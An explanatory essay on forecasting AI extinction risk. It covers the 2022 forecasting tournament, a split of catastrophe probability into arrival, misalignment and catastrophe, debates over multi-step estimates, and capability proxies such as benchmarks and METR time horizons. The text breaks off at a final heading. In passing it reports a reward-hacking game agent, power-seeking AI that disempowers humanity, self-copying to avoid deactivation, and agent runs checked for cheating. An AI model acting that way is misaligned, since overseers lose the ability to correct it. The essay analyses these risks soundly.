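# Why capability and benchmark proxies test AI timelines but not alignment difficulty

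## What is the disagreement about AI extinction, and what are proxy questions for?

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence kills every human. People's estimates of this risk differ, some by a factor of more than a hundred. Forecasting researchers sort these people into two camps. The *concerned* put the chance that AI wipes out humanity, or permanently ruins it, at roughly 10% or more this century. The *skeptics* put it far below 1%, though most of them also call the risk serious.

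A government that weighs the cost of a safety rule against a possible disaster multiplies the damage by the disaster's probability, so a tenfold gap in the probability becomes a tenfold gap in the rule's estimated value. The economist Matt Clancy had the same problem when he estimated whether faster science is worth the dangers it creates. His results depended heavily on whose forecasts he used, as Rodriguez and Harris (2024) recount in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

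### The 2022 tournament

The two sets of forecasts Clancy had to choose between came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June through October 2022. The institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters among the 169 participants. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts, on matters such as foreign elections or the price of gold. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate or long-run risks in general. Only 32 of them specialised in AI, so the median AI expert's estimate comes from a small group.

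Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read the other teams' forecasts and revised again. Everyone answered the long-range questions, such as the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, plus a random selection from 45 questions about the nearer future. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes.

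These are the final median forecasts for 2100. In rows about a single human-made cause, the experts are specialists in that field.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Human extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | about the same |
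| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI | 12% | 2.13% |

The last two rows cover the outcome that the tournament called "catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the groups differed most, in percentage points, on AI. Their estimates for AI extinction differ about eightfold. They agreed almost exactly on risks such as asteroids, and Karger takes this as evidence that specialists do not simply exaggerate every danger. That inference is fair but limited, because both groups could consult the same estimates of how often large asteroids strike, and AI has no such record. The institute also found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to do the same for nuclear war and biological threats, so part of the disagreement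 may come from a general sense of how fragile the world is.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat. Karger also mentions pressures in the other direction: the most worried specialists may have thought a long tournament a poor use of their time, and three superforecasters declined to take part because they did not believe in the risks. He warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians.

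Four months of paid argument changed forecasts of AI extinction little. Before any discussion, the median AI expert gave a 6% chance of AI extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.5%; by the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the ratio fell only from twelvefold to eightfold, and Karger puts little weight on the change because the news of those months could have caused it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants sought evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially as the prospect of an embarrassing result receded. They also report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts and unremarkable short-range ones. This fits their explanation, but it fits equally well with a belief that the trouble starts only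 after AI becomes very capable, which would give nobody a reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

A smaller and more intensive study in 2023 recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that by the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among concerned participants and 0.12% among skeptics. These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's, because "existential catastrophe" here includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, and the organisers picked people from the two ends of the range. Many of the skeptics still considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

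The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups have since raised their expectations of AI's impact, over the nine months to spring 2026. In a further survey that May and June, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10% if it is rapid. The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance of this at 70% and experts at 62%. The two groups disagree about harm on the scale of the whole species, but hardly about whether AI will hurt people.

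### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasters normally earn trust through a record. They answer many questions, the results come in, and researchers compare the probabilities with what happened.

This method does not work for a question about extinction by 2100. The answer would come too late to help anyone decide what to do, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to record it. Survival would hardly favour either side. Extinction estimates of 3% and 0.38% imply survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, so survival is only about 1.03 times as probable on the lower estimate. If centuries were independent and equally dangerous, humanity would have to survive more than a hundred of them before the evidence favoured the lower estimate by twenty to one. Even with estimates of 20% and 0.12%, a century without catastrophe would favour the skeptics by only 1.25 to one. An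 earlier date does not help, because most participants thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely and so expected the same answer.

Another problem is that the numbers themselves may be unreliable. Karger says most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. To see how people handle much smaller probabilities, the organisers asked several hundred members of the public about the same risks. Their median answer for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The organisers then asked the same people again, this time showing them a list of eight or ten rare events with known probabilities. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the organisers cut the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. These respondents may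 have meant "very unlikely" all along and had no feel for the figures. At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the test on the experts or the superforecasters, who have more practice with probabilities, so it was unknown how far their estimates would shift.

### Proxy questions

A proxy question is a forecasting question that resolves early and that people use as evidence about one that resolves late or never, such as whether AI will cause extinction. Months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are of doubtful relevance to extinction, while the clearly relevant ones may take decades to resolve. They proposed addressing both problems, partly by building clusters of early warning signs, each closely tied to the long-run outcome but only loosely tied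 to the others, so that every sign adds new information.

The other part was reciprocal scoring, in which separate teams of accurate forecasters try to predict each other's median answer. This allows forecasts to be scored within days, even on questions that may never resolve, and the tournament paid bonuses based on these scores. The participants who did best at it gave lower estimates of every risk. But predicting what other forecasters think is a different skill from predicting what AI will do, and a forecaster who was right when the others were wrong would score badly.

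A proxy question can provide evidence in two ways. It can test the forecasters, since if the concerned turn out more accurate about 2024, perhaps they deserve more trust about 2100. The result can also bear on the risk itself, as a warning sign would, regardless of who predicted it. Both uses require the camps to expect different answers, or at least to interpret the same answer differently. But the short-range forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI hardly differed from those of the third least worried. Karger calls it "completely wishful thinking" to expect that two years of results will reveal who was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports no link between accuracy and views on risk in the first 38 questions scored. To find better questions, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and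 three superforecasters and generated 75 candidates, described in *Conditional Trees* (2024).

### Capability, alignment and the thesis

Most proxy questions about AI concern capability, meaning what a system can do or what its developers built it with. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems on which researchers compare AI systems. MATH, for example, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the tournament asked for the best score that any system would reach on it. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to build a model. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The tournament asked about a related quantity, the cost in dollars of the largest training run. Questions like these are popular because the figures are often public, they arrive within a year or two, and people who agree on little else can agree on them.

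An AI system is aligned when it reliably does what its developers intend. If a programmer asks an aligned coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, it fixes the program or reports that it cannot. A misaligned system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, without finishing the race. This was harmless in a game, but people concerned about AI extinction fear the same fault in a system that can outwit the people who try to correct it.

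According to the organisers' summary, tournament participants argued over how fast AI would progress, whether developers could align it, and whether people would keep deploying it if it looked dangerous. The more worried participants expected faster progress, harder alignment and continued deployment. The less worried thought that progress would slow, that developers would manage alignment better, and that regulation or collective restraint would keep risky systems out of use. The two sides did differ about capability, but by less than their extinction forecasts suggest. Experts forecast that advanced AI, which the organisers defined by a long list of abilities, would arrive in 2046, while superforecasters forecast 2060. Karger concluded that the real disagreement was over whether that progress would bring danger and whether regulators would step in.

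This suggests that capability proxies test when powerful AI will arrive, but the two camps disagree mostly about what happens once it does. The 2023 study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

If both statements hold, a run of correct forecasts about benchmarks and computing power could do little to settle the disagreement about extinction. But either statement could be wrong, so the thesis needs testing. Fourteen years is not a trivial difference, and if the camps mean different things by "advanced" or "powerful", timing could explain more of their disagreement than it seems to. Some results that look like plain capability, such as a model being able to copy itself to new machines and avoid deactivation, might also be evidence about misalignment.

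## How is the probability of AI catastrophe split into three factors?

Anyone who estimates the risk of extinction from AI has to judge whether very capable AI will exist, whether it will pursue the wrong goals, and whether people could then prevent a disaster. A single percentage hides these judgments, so two people can compare totals without learning where they disagree. A short formula separates them:

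P(X) = P(A) × P(M|A) × P(C|A,M)

X is the event that misaligned AI causes human extinction or permanent collapse by some date, usually 2100. P(A) is *arrival*, the probability that AI capable enough to matter for extinction exists by that date. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(M|A) is *misalignment*, the probability that such AI, if it exists, pursues goals its developers did not intend, in ways that matter. P(C|A,M) is *catastrophe*, the probability that such misaligned AI causes extinction or permanent collapse.

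Suppose Anna thinks powerful AI has an 80% chance of arriving, a 25% chance of being misaligned if it arrives, and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is misaligned. Multiplying these gives a 2% chance of catastrophe. Ben's numbers for the same three factors are 20%, 90% and 90%, which multiply to about 16%. His estimate is about eight times Anna's, even though he thinks powerful AI is far less likely to arrive.

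The formula holds whether or not the three events are independent, as long as each probability assumes the earlier events have happened. Multiplying the probability of arrival by the overall probability that misaligned AI ever exists counts doubts about arrival twice.

The formula's main omission is human misuse of AI. An AI that does exactly what its user asks could help that user build a biological weapon without being misaligned. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of human control from misaligned AI at 2.6%, and the risk from misuse at 8%, about three times as high. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI extinction, reports both figures in a reply to the blogger. Harms adds that people might also lose control gradually, by handing decisions to AI to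 keep up with competitors. A complete total would need extra terms for misuse and gradual loss of control. Forecasters who answer the question "Will AI cause extinction?" may be counting these risks too.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would achieve. His estimates cover the period up to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

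| Factor | Carlsmith's premise | His probability | Product for the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | |
| | There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Misalignment | AI that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | |
| | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 26% |
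| Catastrophe | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | |
| | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 38% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit every premise. His estimate excludes misuse.

Sorting the premises into three factors takes some judgment. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses a similar scheme, with claims about capability, power-seeking and existential consequences. The premise about $1 trillion of damage could go under either misalignment or catastrophe, because it covers both what the AI tries to do and how much harm results. In an appendix, Carlsmith shortened the argument to three premises and put all the harm in the last one. He gave them probabilities of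 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. This moved the boundary between misalignment and catastrophe but barely changed the total. The 52% for arrival is also slightly high, because it covers whether the technology will be affordable and tempting to build, not whether somebody will have built it.

Carlsmith's last factor covers more than extinction. He would probably count permanent AI control as an existential catastrophe even if people survived, while the organisers of the 2023 study counted only extinction or a collapse of population or output lasting at least a million years. His 5% and the concerned participants' 20% are therefore probabilities of different outcomes.

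Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations were on his mind. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises in that note. Raising the probability of arrival from 52% to 100% and changing nothing else would give a total of only 9.9%, so he had probably also become more pessimistic about misalignment or catastrophe.

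### Where the two camps part

Participants in the 2023 study also forecast whether powerful AI would exist by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants. The two groups' final catastrophe estimates, 0.12% and 20%, differ by a factor of about 167.

Dividing each camp's probability of catastrophe by its probability that powerful AI arrives gives the implied chance of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. That chance is about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned.

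Because the factors multiply, it is hard to say what share of a ratio each one explains. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the factors' contributions sum to the logarithm of the ratio. On a base-10 scale, a tenfold difference counts as 1 and a hundredfold difference as 2.

| | Skeptics | Concerned | Ratio | Base-10 logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 0.98 | −0.01 |
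| Catastrophe, given powerful AI (implied) | 0.13% | 23% | 170 | 2.23 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 2.22 |

On this definition, the arrival factor explains none of the gap between the skeptics and the concerned. Its contribution is slightly negative, because the skeptics thought powerful AI was slightly more likely than the concerned did.

These are medians of different questions, and the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. For example, if three people give arrival 90%, 50% and 10%, and give catastrophe after arrival 1%, 50% and 90%, in the same order, their totals are 0.9%, 25% and 9%. The median total is 9%, but multiplying the two medians gives 25%. The implied figures in the table may therefore match no participant's opinion. Even so, differences over arrival can explain little of the disagreement about the total. A median of 88% means that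 at least half of those who answered gave 88% or more. Since no probability exceeds 100%, differences over arrival among those people could change the total by a factor of 1.14 at most.

The size of the total gap depends on how one summarises each camp. The mean estimates were 0.46% for the skeptics and 23.8% for the concerned participants, which differ by a factor of 52, but the most worried skeptic (2%) was close to the least worried concerned participant (2.4%). A logarithmic scale also magnifies differences between tiny numbers. On that scale, the step from 0.0001% to 0.1% is larger than the step from 0.1% to 20%, although few governments would act differently on 0.1% than on 0.0001%.

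The medians do not show how the remaining factor of 170 divides between misalignment and catastrophe. For the concerned, the two factors multiply to 23%, so each must be at least 23%. The skeptics' 0.13% could be a 13% chance of misalignment followed by a 1% chance of catastrophe, or 1% followed by 13%. Those are very different beliefs about how hard it is to make AI do what people intend.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that, before 2100, AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period. The median answer was 1% among skeptics and 32% among the concerned. This is a 32-fold gap, or 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, compared with 2.2 for existential catastrophe. Roughly a third of the gap on existential catastrophe therefore seems to come from disagreement about whether mass death would lead to the end of civilisation. One possible reason is that some skeptics think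 it would be very difficult to kill people in remote places. The other two-thirds remains even for a disaster that could leave billions alive.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main sources of the disagreement. One is how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, which concerns misalignment. Two others, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI and how well society would respond to the danger, mostly concern catastrophe. The fourth is how long AI will take to surpass humans by a wide margin in every relevant domain, which would explain some of the gap if "arrival" meant reaching that level.

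### Do long chains of reasoning understate the risk?

Many people who worry about AI distrust estimates that multiply several steps together. In a 2016 Facebook post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing shaped much of the concern about AI extinction, called the problem with such estimates the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who had listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each one, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

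Yudkowsky blamed three errors. First, people find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the early steps had happened. In Carlsmith's argument, for example, someone estimating the chance that power-seeking AI disempowers humanity should picture a world in which AI has already done $1 trillion of damage despite developers' tests and regulators' precautions. That world is probably bad at correcting mistakes. Second, people forget that an outcome may be reachable without some of the steps. Third, people avoid extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of steps makes almost anything look unlikely. Six steps at 80% each multiply to 26%, and ten multiply to 11%.

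Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the odds that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Yudkowsky cited that estimate as an especially bad case. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, that he had looked for alternative routes and found them much less likely, and that he wanted to see more examples of how the method performed before anyone called it a fallacy. In the same discussion, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme that identified the first superforecasters, recalled that the best forecasters there used staged estimates constantly. The evidence on both sides is thin, consisting of Yudkowsky's one striking failure and the former participant's recollection.

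Carlsmith knew of the objection and listed much the same errors himself. He called his figure a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of his premises were false. He wrote the shorter version of his argument partly as a check, but it is a weak one because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also noted that people who merge the steps and estimate the conclusion directly may forget how many things must all happen.

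In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Harms, agreed that the risk was at least 5% but called that figure "much too low" and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argued that the usual chain of conditions is applied to the wrong outcome. In his view, survival requires many things to go right: researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build the AI must manage it safely, and somebody must find a way to deploy it that stops others from destroying the world. He called ruin *disjunctive* because failure at any one of these points is enough to cause it.

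When people give middling probabilities, the estimate depends heavily on whether they start from the requirements for catastrophe or for survival. If there are three requirements and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 12.5% when catastrophe needs all three and 87.5% when survival does. Soares's version has the same weakness as the one he criticises, because its requirements are correlated. A society competent enough to solve alignment is also more likely to deploy AI carefully, so multiplying moderate probabilities for each requirement would make survival look too unlikely.

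Rosenberg and colleagues found that the skeptics in their study doubted that theoretical arguments with several steps were much use for forecasting, while concerned participants gave them more weight. To skeptics, each step is another place where the reasoning may be wrong, and the historical pattern of slow change is a safer guide. Concerned participants started instead from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived on most continents. If that is the right comparison, catastrophe is the normal result when a more intelligent species appears, and it does not require a long chain of unlucky events.

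Bentham's Bulldog and Harms had this argument over the 2.6% estimate, which came from a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The estimate's five stages fit easily into the three factors. The blogger gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent AI. He gave a 70% chance that ordinary training would make it safe and, if not, a 70% chance that better methods would, which leaves a 9% chance of misalignment if the AI is built. He then gave a 60% chance that people would catch the dangerous AI in time and shut it down and, if they failed, a 20% chance that it could not defeat humanity anyway. That leaves a 32% chance that a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe.

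He knew of the multiple-stage fallacy and answered that he had conditioned each stage on the earlier ones. He added that people also make the reverse error of accepting a detailed story without multiplying the chances that each part is true. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good but thought that saying so was not enough. He objected in particular to the blogger's habit of giving each step a cautious, moderate probability. As an example, Harms treated each of the next hundred years as a stage and gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving each one. Each step sounds safe, but the chance of disaster over the century is 63%.

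The three-factor formula is an identity, so it can express any of these opinions. Someone who shares Soares's view could put 95% on arrival, 97% on misalignment and 98% on catastrophe, which multiply to about 90%. The many ways to fail at alignment would then be a reason for the 97%. The dispute is over which numbers people should put in and whether they are willing to use extreme ones.

The comparison between the camps is also less exposed to the fallacy than Carlsmith's total is. Carlsmith multiplied guesses, so their errors compound, whereas the calculation for the 2023 study starts from totals that the participants gave directly and divides out arrival. Readers who doubt the distinction between misalignment and catastrophe can merge the two, as in a two-premise argument that Svarc discusses in *Defending Alignment*: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity.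 Arrival would still explain none of the gap between the camps. The separate sizes of the misalignment and catastrophe factors are much less certain, because the totals alone do not determine them.

### What public debates about AI risk turn on

Unlike most people who argue about AI, the 22 participants in the 2023 study spent weeks carefully stating their reasons. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied ordinary public argument in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-running interview programme, from April 2018 to March 2026. They used language models to identify each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones, and to sort the premises into five types: definitions, current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and value judgments.

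The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. For these, the models looked for clashing premises and marked a clash as a *root* if it did not merely follow from another disagreement. In an average pair, 40% of the roots concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% current facts and 11% values, although current facts made up 39% of the premises.

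The speakers thus mostly agreed about the present and that extinction would be bad, but disagreed about how AI will develop and what it will lead to. Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern by a very different method. The match is not conclusive, because podcast guests are a selected group, people's public reasons may differ from their private ones, and language models did the sorting. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but it is harder to judge which clash is at the root of a disagreement than to extract an argument.

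Koçak and colleagues summarise the debate on existential risk as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose makers can predict and control it, while pessimists see a process whose abilities and failures its makers cannot foresee. The most common pessimistic arguments were that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans (made by 12 speakers) and that the technology would advance faster than humans could oversee it. One optimistic reply was that designed machines, unlike evolved animals, have no drives that would lead them to harm people. These arguments concern misalignment and catastrophe.

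Some of the disagreement was still about arrival. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. In one of the pairs that the researchers describe in detail, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that the dangers are manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They disagree about whether one failure would be irreversible and whether past technologies are a guide, which are questions about catastrophe. They also disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and five of their seven clashes depend on this question.

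## What do benchmark scores, compute figures and time horizons test?

Much of the argument between LeCun and Yampolskiy was about how fast AI's abilities will grow, and forecasters use capability proxies to answer that kind of question. The most common proxies are scores on fixed tests, the amount of computation developers use for a model, and the length of task a model can finish. All of these describe the present. To get an arrival date, a forecaster must add a trend (a guess about how fast the figure will change) and a threshold (a guess about the value at which AI becomes capable enough to matter). New measurements test the trend every few months but hardly test the threshold, which nobody can check until AI of that kind exists.

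### Benchmark scores and the tournament's results

A benchmark score is usually the percentage of a test's problems that a model gets right. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and QuALITY consists of questions about long passages of text. To predict when models will reach a chosen score, a forecaster plots the best score from each year and extends the line.

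Nobody knows what MMLU score a model would need before it could do a lawyer's job, or whether any score would show that. Scores also stop at 100%, so a test on which the best models are already near the top cannot show whether next year's models are better. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with this ceiling by combining many benchmarks into one scale. This makes long trends visible, but a ten-point rise on the index still does not correspond to any particular job or danger.

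The 2022 tournament avoided the problem of thresholds by asking participants to forecast the benchmark scores themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute has since calculated how much probability each group assigned to the actual results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
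| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad is an annual contest for school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts thought each result was two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did, but both groups put the probability of each below 50%. AI improved faster than either group expected.

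The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered biological and nuclear weapons and climate technology, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough to be chance. On climate technology both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. A person who expects every technology to advance quickly would have done well on the AI benchmarks and badly on hydrogen, so a good record on AI may partly reflect general optimism about technology.

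Individual participants were also no more accurate than two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still wasn't clearly more accurate than extending the trend. This gives some support to forecasters who extend trends, as most of those who work with compute and time horizons do. It doesn't show whose views on extinction risk to trust, because those views were unrelated to accuracy on these questions.

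### Training compute

Analysts estimate training compute by multiplying together the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the length of the training run, and the fraction of that time the chips spend doing useful work. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but better algorithms can produce the same ability with less. Forecasters combine the two as *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and architectures (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

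Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better software makes each operation three times as useful each year. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. If powerful AI needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model, it is about 2.8 years away, and if it needs 12,000 times as much, it is about 3.8 years away. A twelvefold error in the threshold moves the date by only one year, so a forecaster can be very unsure about the threshold and still give a fairly narrow range of dates.

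The growth rate matters more. If effective compute grew about 3.5-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the wait for a thousandfold increase would double to 5.6 years. Unexpected changes in chip spending are therefore evidence about AI timelines. However, spending data can't show whether 1,000 times today's effective compute would be enough.

### How METR measures a time horizon

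Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the time horizon because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. They wanted a measure in units that people understand, so they expressed the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs to finish it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation measures time horizons. METR collects more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a computer can check. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives unusually slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. It then runs an AI agent (a model with software tools that let it act) six times on each task, and reviewers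 look for runs in which the agent cheated.

Statisticians then fit a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log₂ t))

The constant *a* reflects how capable the agent is, and *b* reflects how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of *t* at which the curve passes through one half. The 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/b doublings. If *b* is 0.6, that is 2.3 doublings, so an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two hours.

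The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks, and agents usually finish much faster. The agent has an even chance of success on average across tasks of that length, but its chance on each task varies. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares agents with people who come to a task without background, such as a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the project would be faster.

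When METR introduced the measure, time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, according to a review of the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and finds that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

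To turn this into a date, a forecaster picks a target horizon. One working year (about 2,000 hours) is 6.2 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months and ends in autumn 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes until summer 2030. The doubling time could also keep shrinking. If every doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach a year after 17 months and become infinite after 36 months, because the shrinking intervals add up to a finite total. Forecasters disagree about whether to expect doubling times to keep shrinking. One argument that they will is that somebody who can run a one-year project needs few new skills to run a two-year one.

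### From a time horizon to an automated researcher

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's time-horizon measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group's forecasting model shows what has to happen between a time horizon and an arrival date.

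The first milestone in the model is the *Automated Coder*, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters choose a time horizon they think such a system would need. They use past AI models to estimate how much effective compute corresponds to that horizon, then project effective compute forward from expected growth in chips, staff and software research. The projection includes a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the coding, which speeds up software research and produces better AI sooner.

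In the model, the loop leads from the first milestone, the Automated Coder, to a *Superhuman AI Researcher*, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Next comes *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which beats the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The time from the Automated Coder to these later milestones depends on how fast AI improves at research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

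AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had shortened the doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and had cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one. That threefold cut is 1.6 doublings, so it alone brought the date forward by six or seven months. The new doubling time came from measurements, but the new requirement was a judgment that no benchmark result could confirm.

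The group came to see this as a serious weakness. By August 2026 it doubted that any finite time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and it had added two other ways to set the threshold, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on *uplift*. Uplift is how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it. In the simplest version of the uplift method, (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate until it reaches the level of an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's median guesses were a present uplift of 2, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months. Growing (uplift − 1) from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to about May 2028.

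The present uplift in this calculation is very uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI sped up their own work about fourfold on average. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who find AI most useful were less willing to take part. With the same doubling time and target, the calculation gives a date of September 2027 for an uplift of 4 and May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2.

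Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also graded their own scenario, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They found that progress was behind the scenario, with quantitative measures advancing at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

### The November 2026 forecasts

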